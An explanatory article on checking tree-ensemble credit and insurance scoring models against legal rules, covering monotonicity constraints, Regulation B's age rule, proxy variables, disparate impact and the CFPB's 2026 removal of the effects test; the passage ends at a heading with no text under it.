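# Verifying that deployed scoring models obey legal constraints on their behaviour

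## Scoring models and what it means to verify them

A scoring model is a statistical model that turns facts about a person into a number. Lenders, insurers and employers use these scores to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and whom to interview. The law bars firms from using some facts at all (a US lender may not use race, for example) and from counting others against the person. In some places it also limits how far outcomes may differ between groups. Verifying a scoring model means checking, by proof or by measurement, whether it obeys these rules.

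A traditional scoring model is a weighted sum of inputs such as income and years in the same job. It is easy to check because each input has a single weight, whose sign shows whether more of that input helps or hurts every applicant. Many firms now use models that combine hundreds of decision trees, in which the same input can help one applicant and hurt another. Most of the difficulty in verifying scoring models comes from this.

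### From an applicant to a decision

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one input with a threshold, for instance by checking whether income is below 300. An applicant starts at the root, at the top of the tree, and goes left if the test holds and right otherwise, until the path ends at a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, which is the tree's output for every applicant who reaches it.

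One tree predicts crudely, so developers combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting adds them up, building each tree to correct the errors of those before it. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes one of the best-known gradient boosting programs. In each round, the program compares its current predictions with whether past borrowers repaid, then grows the tree that most reduces the remaining error. To get a leaf's value, it adds up the prediction errors of the borrowers in that leaf and divides by the sum of two numbers, a measure of how uncertain their predictions still are and a constant that keeps the value small. Suppose a leaf contains ten past borrowers, each with a predicted chance of repaying of 0.5, and eight of them repaid. The errors sum to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, and the uncertainty measure is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5.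 With a constant of 1, the leaf's value is 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. The program then usually multiplies this value by a small "learning rate" so that later trees have errors left to correct.

The sum of leaf values is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a good outcome divided by the chance of a bad one. A standard formula, the sigmoid, turns log-odds into a probability. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, give a toy loan model with three trees and three inputs: income, race (as a numbered category) and age. An applicant with income 500, race category 1 and age 40 reaches leaves worth 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72:

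0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27, and 1 / (1 + e^−2.27) ≈ 0.91.

The last step is the cutoff. In the toy model it is one half, so this applicant is eligible. A lender with a cutoff of 0.95 would turn the same person down on the same score. (Working models also add a starting value to the sum, as in the formula in *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on proving cryptographically how a firm trained its model.)

The first tree in the toy model tests race. It then sends applicants in categories 0 and 1 to different leaves depending on income, but everyone in category 2 or above to a single leaf whatever they earn. This is easy to spot in a drawing of three trees, but nobody will find it by looking through a model with five hundred.

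XGBoost also sends an applicant with a missing input down a default branch, chosen during training as the direction that better fitted the past data. An applicant with no recorded income therefore still gets a score, by a route that no person chose, so a rule about how income may affect the score has to cover missing income as well.

### Why firms score with trees

Facts about applicants usually come as a table, with one row per person and one column per fact, and gradient boosting has long been the leading method for such data. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all AI uses. Transformers, the next most common type of model, made up 10%. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026)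 still describes boosted trees as the standard choice for an accurate credit scorecard, with simpler logistic models as the reference that industry and regulators compare against.

Accuracy alone no longer explains the preference. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results. These are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on large numbers of mostly synthetic tables. They predict for a new table without retraining. Their lead was largest where data were scarce or defaults rare. *TabArena* (2025), an earlier comparison on 51 tasks, had already found that neural networks matched or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found a near three-way tie. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for an older version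 of TabPFN, boosted trees were best on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%.

Part of the advantage trees keep over neural networks is practical. Jiang and colleagues found that trees were much faster to train and were strongest on data with lopsided distributions. Incomes and debts are distributed this way. A tree only tests whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so one enormous income does not distort it.

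Apart from accuracy, trees have the advantage that a trained ensemble is a fixed, finite list of thresholds and leaf values. The toy loan model's trees have three, four and two leaves, which gives 24 combinations of leaves. The applicant above shares a combination with everyone who has an income from 300 up to 600, a race category of 0 or 1 and an age under 50, so they all score exactly 0.91. Zhao and colleagues use this structure, which neural networks lack, to reason about every possible applicant at once. A tabular foundation model is harder still to verify because it reads a table of past cases each time it predicts, so its behaviour can change when the firm changes that table, even without retraining.

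DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) covers the regulators' follow-up survey of 196 firms, published in October 2026. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems reported in the survey. That figure includes all kinds of systems, nearly a third of them in operations and IT, so it is poor evidence about how firms score people. No more than 9% of the firms that answered in detail expected to let AI agents carry out sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes within a year.

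### The system around the model

The model is one component of the system that makes the decision. There are seven places in that system where a lender can break the simple rule that a higher income must never lower an applicant's chance of approval.

| Part of the system | What it does | How a higher income could hurt the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Supply facts from applicants, credit bureaus and payroll firms | A payroll firm sends monthly instead of yearly pay for one well-paying employer |
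| Input processing | Turns raw facts into model inputs | Software blanks any income too large for its field, and the blank follows the default branch |
| Knockout rules | Decline some applicants before scoring | A fraud rule declines anyone who states an income above a fixed limit |
| Model | Produces the score | The leaf for incomes above 300 has a lower value than the leaf below, and no other tree makes up the difference |
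| Calibration | Adjusts scores to match observed repayment | The lender fits a separate adjustment for each income band, and the next band up has a harsher one |
| Cutoff | Turns the score into a yes or no | The lender sets a stricter cutoff on a product it offers only to high earners |
| Human override | Lets staff depart from the result | An underwriter distrusts an unusually high income and declines |

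A proof about the trained model covers one row of this table.

The case of Earnest Operations, a US student lender, shows how far real complaints can spread across the rows. Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that ABA Banking Journal, in *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), dated to 10 July 2025. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, sets out what the state alleged:

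- **An input.** Until September 2017 the model for refinancing student loans gave weight to the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.
- **A knockout rule.** Until June 2023 Earnest automatically declined anyone without at least a green card, before they had submitted a full application.
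- **Overrides.** Written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could depart from it on both approval and price, with no set way of recording why, and a single manual adjustment could carry an applicant across the approval threshold.
- **The refusal letter.** US lenders must tell people specifically why they turned them down. Staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out education variables the model was using, and when the true reason was missing they picked another.

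The refinancing model was at first a scorecard with weights chosen by people, so the allegations do not depend on the use of decision trees. A proof about the model might have caught little of what was alleged. The knockout rule, the overrides and the letters were all outside the model. The college default rate was an input to the model, but a proof that changing an applicant's race cannot change the score would have missed it, because that input describes a college. The allegation about the default rate concerns a different kind of requirement.

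### Properties of every input and properties of a population

Some requirements, called all-inputs properties here, must hold for every possible applicant. One example is the income rule applied to the model's score, which requires that if two applicants differ only in income, the one with the higher income must not get the lower score. This is a monotonicity constraint, a requirement that the score never falls when one input rises and the others stay fixed. A single pair of applicants who break the rule shows that the model violates it, but testing a million pairs without finding a failure does not establish that the model obeys it, because an untested pair may still break the rule.

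A proof can establish that a scoring model obeys a constraint. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes verification as a search that either shows the property holds or returns a concrete counterexample. One of its sample questions is whether two people who differ only in a protected trait, such as sex or race, can get different decisions. Tree ensembles have a finite structure, which makes such a search possible in principle, but it can still take a lot of computation. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 nominal combinations of leaves, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of these are contradictory and can be discarded, but no known method is fast on every model.

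Other requirements, called population properties, concern averages or rates across a group of people. The usual example is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.75. The trees alone cannot prove or refute that figure, because it depends on who applied. The same model can produce a different ratio next month or in another city. The ratio is also an estimate, which more data can make more precise but cannot prove. With 100 people in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points in approval rates has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. With 10,000 in each group, the interval shrinks to about 14 to 16.

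One measure that seems to connect the two kinds, but is easy to misread, is the share of possible inputs for which changing a protected trait changes the decision. Zhao and colleagues compute bounds on this share. A developer learns much more from these bounds than from one counterexample, since a fault covering a third of the input space needs different repairs from a fault in a small part of it. But the share counts an improbable combination of age and income as much as a common one, so a fault in 1% of the input space might affect no real applicants or a great many.

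Neither kind of property implies the other. A model can produce a wide gap in approval rates between racial groups even if it does not use race as an input, because other inputs, like the college default rate, can create the gap. Approval rates can also be equal when the model treats individuals differently by race, if the advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

### Enforcing, verifying and auditing

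Enforcing a property means restricting training so that the finished model should have it. For example, the developer can make the training program reject any split that would let the score fall as income rises.

Verifying a scoring model means checking the finished model, regardless of what its training was meant to achieve. In a bank, an internal validator who is independent of the developers does this work. US banking regulators revised their expectations for it in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Models trained under a constraint still need validation, because a developer can attach the constraint to the wrong column or forget to switch it on, and the constraint does not cover a calibration step added after training. The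 validator can try to prove an all-inputs property, but can only measure a population property on data.

Auditing is an examination from outside the firm. A hired auditor sees what the contract allows, which may be the model file or only a spreadsheet of past decisions. A regulator can demand much more. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, for example, drew on Earnest's internal chat messages, in which staff worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments, a concern that no test of a model would have revealed.

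In practice, which of these checks anyone can carry out depends on their access to the model. A proof requires the trees themselves, which a firm that buys its scores may not have. DIGIT reported that in the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. In the same survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them, and only around half of the firms that answered in detail reported ongoing monitoring. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of bought-in models.

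The Earnest settlement addresses access by requiring the company to keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with their parameters and the dates each was in use. For every application, the company must also store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff or software used that prediction, and the outcome. An examiner can use these records to trace an applicant's refusal to the part of the system that produced it.

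## Turning a legal rule into a testable property

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for scoring models in ordinary words, often with a much simpler kind of model in mind. A tester needs either a true-or-false statement about the model or a quantity to estimate. Translating a rule into one of these takes legal judgement as well as mathematics, because if the formula misstates the rule, a model can be proved to satisfy the formula and still break the rule.

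### Four forms of rule

An applicant with inputs x has a score f(x), where higher is better, and a decision D(x), which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In this notation, most of the rules take one of four forms.

| Form | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | A higher income must not lower the score | f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in income and x′ has the higher income |
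| Non-use of an input | Race must not affect the score | f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in race |
| Limit on group outcomes | No group's approval rate may fall too far below the highest | P(D = 1 in group g) ≥ t × the highest group's rate, for every group g |
| Duty to give reasons | A refused applicant must learn why | For every x with D(x) = 0, the stated reasons R(x) are the inputs that did most to lower f(x) |

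Direction and non-use are all-inputs properties, and a limit on group outcomes is a population property. The duty to give reasons covers both the model and the procedure that picks the reasons, so a firm can breach it even when nothing is wrong with the model. Testers often loosen the non-use formula to |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, which is called feature sensitivity. If the law bans an input outright, ε should be zero.

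Some legal rules fit these forms more easily than others, and Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), has both easy and hard examples. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, publishes the rules on using information, with official commentary, in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A lender may consider whether an applicant's home has a telephone but not whether the applicant has a telephone listing, so the ban on using listings is a pure non-use rule. The rule on pensions is harder to test because a lender may not discount income for being a pension but may consider how likely the income is to continue. If a tester swaps a wage for a pension of the same amount and the score drops, the lender may have broken the rule. Whether it has depends on whether it had evidence about that applicant's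 actual circumstances, and a model given only the type of income has no such evidence.

### The age rule in Regulation B

Age is the one protected trait that a US credit scoring model may use as a variable. The condition is that the model must not assign the age of an elderly applicant a "negative factor or value". In its definitions, the CFPB sets "elderly" at 62 or older and counts age in full years since birth. A factor is negative if either of two things is true:

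- it is less favourable to elderly applicants than the lender's own experience warrants, or
- it is less favourable than the factor for whichever younger class the lender favours most on the basis of age.

The comparison with the most favoured younger class is easy to check on a traditional scorecard. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), a circular with an early draft of the rule, has a worked example. If a lender gives its best age score to people aged 55 to 60, a 65-year-old must get at least as good a score for age. With p(a) for the points given at age a, the requirement is

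p(a) ≥ p(b) for every a ≥ 62 and every b < 62.

Anyone can check this by reading down one column of the scorecard.

A tree ensemble has no such column, so the score has to be written f(a, z), where a is age and z is all the other inputs. There are now two reasonable ways to read the rule. On the per-applicant reading, becoming elderly may not hurt anyone:

f(a, z) ≥ f(b, z) for every a ≥ 62, every b < 62 and every z.

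Under the class reading, the tester fixes a reference population, assigns everyone in it each age in turn while keeping z unchanged, and compares the average scores. The average for ages 62 and over must be at least as high as the highest average for any younger age band.

These readings can conflict. For example, a model might have only two inputs, the applicant's age, which matters only by band, and the length of their credit history. Half of the reference population has a long history and half has a short one.

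| | Under 40 | 40 to 61 | 62 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 600 | 640 | 690 |
| Short history | 600 | 620 | 600 |
| Average | 600 | 630 | 645 |

The model passes the class reading, since 645 is more than 630. It fails the per-applicant reading, because an applicant with a short history loses 20 points on turning 62. If the cutoff is 610, the lender approves that applicant at 61 and refuses them at 62. The class result also depends on the reference population. If only a fifth of that population has a long history, the averages become 624 for the 40 to 61 band and 618 for the elderly, and the model fails the class reading too. It passes that reading only if at least two-sevenths of the population has a long history.

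The official text supports both readings. Under the general comment on scoring systems, lenders must treat applicants of 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones, which seems to protect each applicant individually. The passage on systems with several scorecards refers to elderly applicants "as a class". Neither passage was written for a model in which age interacts with other inputs. A developer who has the choice should aim for the per-applicant reading, because a model that satisfies it for every z also satisfies it on average over any population.

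Comparing the average score of the lender's actual elderly applicants with that of its younger ones does not test the rule on either reading. Older applicants may have lower incomes or longer credit histories, and the comparison mixes the effects of those differences with the effect of age.

#### Scorecards split by age

Some lenders divide applicants by age and score each group with its own scorecard. Suppose one card covers applicants under 30 and another covers everyone else. Under the commentary, this system does not score age, because the elderly share a card with a wide range of younger people. A 65-year-old may well score lower on the second card than a 25-year-old with identical finances scores on the first. The per-applicant formula would then report a violation in a system that the commentary permits. If the lender instead gives the elderly a card covering a narrower age range,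 the system does score age, and the lender must ensure that it assigns no negative value to the age of elderly applicants as a class.

A tester therefore has to know how a firm segments its applicants before choosing a formula. A tree ensemble whose only age threshold is 30 computes the same kind of function as the permitted pair of scorecards, but it is a single model with age as an input. The commentary describes only separate scorecards, so a cautious developer will assume that such an ensemble scores age.

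#### What the trees cannot show

The comparison with "the creditor's experience" needs repayment data. Suppose a lender's records show that, with other inputs equal, elderly applicants repay well enough to earn 30 points for age, and the best younger class earns 15. A model that gives the elderly 20 points passes the comparison with the younger class but still breaks the rule, because 20 is less than experience warrants. A model may, however, give the elderly more points than experience warrants. If the records justified only 5 points, the lender would still have to award at least 15, and Regulation B allows any system to favour the elderly.

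Whether a model may use age also depends on how it is maintained. Only an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system qualifies. The lender must build it from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop it to judge creditworthiness, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* sets no interval, but suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score range or whether current applicants still resemble those used for validation. A lender that buys a model must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the model fails validation, it stops qualifying for that lender, and using age as a predictive variable becomes unlawful even though the model has not changed. Staff who review the score afterwards may not use age as a predictive variable either.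 They may use it only to judge a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant near retirement will have enough income to repay.

#### Why monotonicity in age is more than the rule requires

A monotonicity constraint on age ensures that every elderly applicant scores at least as well as the same applicant at any younger age. It is therefore sufficient for the comparison with younger classes, on both readings. (It does nothing for the comparison with the lender's experience.)

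A scorecard does not have to be monotone in age to satisfy Regulation B's age comparison. For example, a scorecard might give 10 points for ages 18 to 29, 5 for the thirties, 15 for ages 40 to 61, 25 for ages 62 to 74 and 15 from 75 on. The score falls at 30 and again at 75, so it is not monotone. It still satisfies the comparison, because every applicant aged 62 or over gets at least 15 points and no younger applicant gets more than 15. Regulation B restricts only comparisons between these two groups. The law does not require a developer to constrain the whole age range, and doing so gives up any real pattern among younger applicants.

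A verifier can check the weaker requirement directly by searching for two applicants who differ only in age, one 62 or older and the other 61 or younger, where the older applicant scores lower. However, many of these pairs cannot exist. No 20-year-old has a 25-year credit history, so a violation that appears only when comparing a 65-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have one harms nobody. The search therefore needs conditions that exclude impossible applicants, and someone has to justify each condition.

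### Where monotonicity constraints really come from

Few laws require monotonicity itself. The age rule comes close but requires something weaker, and no general US rule makes a lender raise a score when income goes up. Some insurance rating rules restrict the direction of particular factors' effects. Most monotonicity constraints in credit models come from the duty to explain refusals and from internal validators who will not approve a model in which paying bills on time lowers the score.

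The duty applies to what Regulation B calls adverse action. This includes refusing a requested increase in a credit limit, worsening a customer's terms without doing the same to substantially all similar accounts, and refusing credit on roughly the terms requested unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. The lender must give specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to get them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

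The official commentary on reasons for refusing credit was written for scorecards and fits them well. The reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If those people average 50 points for credit history, 55 for income and 40 for existing debts, and a refused applicant has 20, 40 and 45, the shortfalls are 30, 15 and none, so the letter should list credit history first and income second. The lender may use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

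With tree models, the shortfalls may not be well defined. Suppose an applicant with a low income and a short credit history scores 600. Raising either one to the level of a typical approved applicant gives 640, and so does raising both. An explanation method has to divide the 40 points between income and history by some convention, and two reasonable conventions can rank the reasons differently.

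Monotonicity solves the narrower problem of stated reasons that point in the wrong direction. If the model is monotone in income, raising a low income to the benchmark can never lower the score. Without the constraint, a lender can give "insufficient income" as a reason to someone whose score would have been worse with a higher income. The constraint does not make income the principal reason, though, and a lender with a monotone model can still send the wrong letter. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's staff sent wrong letters when they picked reasons from an incomplete menu.

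In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that ticking the nearest box on the agency's sample form is not enough if that box does not reflect the real reason. Circulars are only guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but the duty itself comes from ECOA. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, lists the adverse action section among the parts that the 2026 changes left untouched.

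### Deleting an input leaves its proxies

If a firm deletes a banned input from its model, changing that input cannot change the score, so non-use looks like the easiest rule to verify. But this proof provides almost no evidence about what the model has learned, because other inputs can carry much of the same information.

The EU's ban on sex-based insurance pricing is an example. EU law already prohibited insurers from charging individuals different premiums because of their sex, but an exemption allowed such differences where statistics supported them. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption in March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, with effect from 21 December 2012. For new contracts after that date, a man and a woman who are otherwise identical must pay the same.

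Insurers could comply by removing sex from their models. To see what is left, let z be the remaining inputs, m(z) the expected claims of men with those inputs and w(z) those of women. The best prediction of claims from z alone is

P(man given z) × m(z) + P(woman given z) × w(z).

The first factor in each term is a guess at the customer's sex. The better the other inputs predict sex, the closer the formula's prices are to those the court banned. Any training method that predicts claims well will approximate this formula, even if the developer does not intend it.

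Suppose men cost an insurer 600 a year on average and women 400, and engine size has no effect on claims. Half of the customers are men. Four in ten customers drive a car with a large engine, and 80% of these are men, against 30% of those with a small engine. A model that may not use sex will charge 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560 for a large engine and 460 for a small one. Men then pay 524 on average and women 476. This difference of 48 is about a quarter of the original gap of 200, and it arises from an input that has no effect on claims. A test that switches each customer's sex would not detect it, because the model does not use sex. A few more inputs correlated with sex would restore more of the original gap.

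The law also cannot ban every correlated input, because almost everything is correlated with sex to some degree. In guidelines issued after the ruling, the European Commission accepted motor insurance prices based on engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because it considered engine size a risk factor in its own right. It did not accept prices based on a driver's body size or weight. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on why an input predicts claims, and neither the formula above nor the trees contain that information. An insurer could test it by training a model with sex included and checking whether engine size still predicts claims, but it would need data on its customers' sex, which it may not use to set prices.

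### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law deals with these problems through two doctrines. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A model that gives a different score when only race changes is a clear case, even if the effect on overall approval rates is small. Using a neutral-looking criterion also counts if someone deliberately chose it as a stand-in for race.

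Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers more often, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work.

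For nearly fifty years Regulation B applied the same idea to credit under the name "effects test". The old commentary can be written as three questions about a model f:

1. Is the gap in outcomes between groups large?
2. Does f meet a legitimate business need?
3. Is there another model g that meets the need about as well, with a smaller gap?

The practice was open to challenge if the answer to the first question was yes and either the second answer was no or the third was yes. Only the first question resembles the group-outcome formula in the table, and even there the regulation set no value for t. (The best-known number, the four-fifths rule, comes from employment guidance.)

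The third question is unusual because it ranges over models instead of applicants. A plaintiff can answer it by producing one suitable g. A lender that tries ten thousand alternatives and finds none has good evidence that none exists, but no proof. The answer also depends on how much accuracy a model can lose and still perform "about as well". If a lender accepts no loss, hardly any alternative will qualify.

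### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected trait.

The new commentary changes what an examiner has to verify about an input such as the college default rate that Earnest used. Under the old commentary, the examiner could measure how the input affected approvals of Black and Hispanic applicants and look for a replacement that predicted repayment just as well. Under the new one, the examiner would have to find out why Earnest chose it. Intention is not a property of the function f, so two lenders can run identical trees, one lawfully and one not, and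 the evidence of the difference will be in their emails and design documents.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB bases its case against disparate-impact liability mainly on the wording of the statute. ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", and has called that language of "central importance". ECOA has no such phrase. The CFPB also points out that the Federal Reserve relied only on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. Finally, the agency worries that lenders who fear liability for gaps between groups will avoid models that could expand credit and will start balancing outcomes by race, which it thinks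 raises constitutional problems.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. The main legal objections, and the agency's replies, were these:

- **The Fair Housing Act's lending section has no effects language either.** The Supreme Court still held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the Court explained this only briefly, and that the same section has an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA's exemptions, it argues, all excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment.
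- **ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages.** Critics infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, down to reckless disregard.
- **Courts and agencies have long read the Act the other way.** The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that accepted disparate-impact claims and two that assumed them without deciding. It discounts the two acceptances because neither court analysed the text. (The Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.)
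- **Intent is hard to prove when software makes the decision.** The CFPB's reply is that proxies and pretexts remain illegal, and that any gap in protection is Congress's choice.

The textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on ECOA. The housing precedent is the agency's biggest difficulty, because the agency's answer to it requires reading a good deal into one exemption. The agency's reply on automated models is weak as policy, whatever its legal merit. In the insurance example above, a model reconstructed a trait that nobody wanted it to use, and a rule limited to deliberate proxies does not cover that case.

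Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in federal court in Washington, without asking for a temporary block. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs jointly with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the second suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). That suit also challenges the rule's limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants. Public reports showed no ruling in either case by early December 2026.

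Courts, not the CFPB, make the final decision on what ECOA means, but the Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stopped measuring gaps in July therefore faces limited risk under ECOA, though this protection does not extend to other laws.

### Which limits on group outcomes remain

Whether a gap between groups can still be unlawful in the United States depends on what the score is for.

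| Decision | Law on unjustified gaps, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity loan | Disparate-impact claims remain under the federal Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | State law only, unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA |
| Hiring | Claims remain under federal employment law and some state laws |

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most for the middle row and some business credit. Mortgage lenders have gained much less. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot repeal the Supreme Court's reading of the Fair Housing Act. However, the Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, but not age or marital status, so a mortgage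 model that unintentionally disadvantages older people is now mainly a matter for state law.

In 1991, Congress wrote the burdens of proof for employment disparate-impact claims into statute, so no agency can remove them by rule. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to drop the doctrine wherever they can, which leaves enforcement largely to private plaintiffs and the states. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios for some hiring tools.

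Many of the legal constraints on consumer credit now come from state law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong statutes, and reports that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A lender that uses one model in every state will in practice have to test it against the strictest state law.

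It will have to do so with little federal guidance. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check for gaps. The agency declined, saying that the answer was too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. Under the agency's own reasoning, a lender that changes its model to shrink a racial gap, as state law may require, could be accused of acting because of race. Measuring a gap is much less legally risky than setting different cutoffs by race, which is disparate treatment on any reading. The 2026 rule does not settle how risky it is to choose a less discriminatory model that treats everyone alike, which falls somewhere between the two.

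Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than other states by requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differential impact, in lending, insurance, hiring and other areas. The legislature repealed the act in 2026 with SB 26-189 but left the state's older discrimination laws in place. "Reasonable care" would have been hard to turn into a formula anyway, because it describes how a firm behaves and sets no limit on the model's output.

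The EU's AI Act also sets no maximum gap between groups. Under the act, most systems that score people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or screen them for jobs count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine their data for possible biases and arrange for human oversight. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even after that date, a European lender's liability for unequal outcomes will come mainly from separate discrimination laws, which require an objective justification for any neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group.

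As the engine-size example showed, a firm cannot look for proxies of a trait it has no data on. The same amendments address this problem. The original act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the amendments widen that permission. An insurer looking for proxies of sex never needed the permission, because EU law does not class sex as sensitive data, but a lender looking for proxies of ethnicity does. If the lender has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity, it must still collect or estimate that data before it can look for proxies.

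## Training a tree ensemble to be monotone

Monotonicity is one of the few properties a developer can build into a tree ensemble by changing a single setting. The main gradient boosting programs accept one number for each input: 1 if the output must never fall as the input rises, −1 if it must never rise, and 0 for no constraint. For a score where higher is better, income gets 1. In the many credit models that predict the risk of default instead, income gets −1 and missed payments get 1.

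LightGBM, a widely used alternative to XGBoost, needs the constraint numbers in column order, so adding a column in the middle of the table can shift later constraints onto the wrong inputs. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*, the XGBoost packages for Python and R also accept column names, which avoids this mistake.

### How the program enforces the constraint

XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h*, a source code file from a plugin for accelerator chips, contains the whole method in about 200 lines. Each time the program considers splitting a leaf in two, it does the following:

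1. It computes the value that each new leaf would have.
2. If a value lies outside the bounds that the leaf has inherited from splits higher up, the program moves it to the nearest bound.
3. It works out how much the split would reduce the error. If the split is on a constrained input and the two values run the wrong way, it sets this gain to minus infinity, so the split can never win.
4. It makes the best remaining split. If that split is on a constrained input, the midpoint of the two values becomes a bound on all later leaves on both sides. A split on any other input passes the existing bounds down unchanged.

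Suppose a tree for a credit score first splits on whether income is below 300, with a value of −0.2 on the left (lower incomes) and 0.4 on the right. The value is higher for higher incomes, as the constraint requires, so the program allows the split. It then uses the midpoint of the two values, 0.1, as the maximum for every leaf in the left branch and the minimum for every leaf in the right branch.

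Rejecting wrong-way splits would not be enough without the bound. Suppose the program next splits the left branch on credit history, which has no constraint. The 70% of people there with a short history would get −0.5, and the 30% with a long one would get 0.5. The average is still −0.2, and neither split runs the wrong way. But an applicant with a long history would get 0.5 with an income of 299 and 0.4 with an income of 301. The bound prevents this by lowering the 0.5 to 0.1.

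These bounds guarantee monotonicity. Two applicants who differ only in income follow the same path through a tree until a test on income separates them. After that, the lower earner can only reach leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the higher earner only leaves with values at or above it. The higher earner therefore scores at least as high in every tree, and so in the sum of the trees. A positive learning rate and the sigmoid both preserve this order.

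### Why the midpoint is too strict

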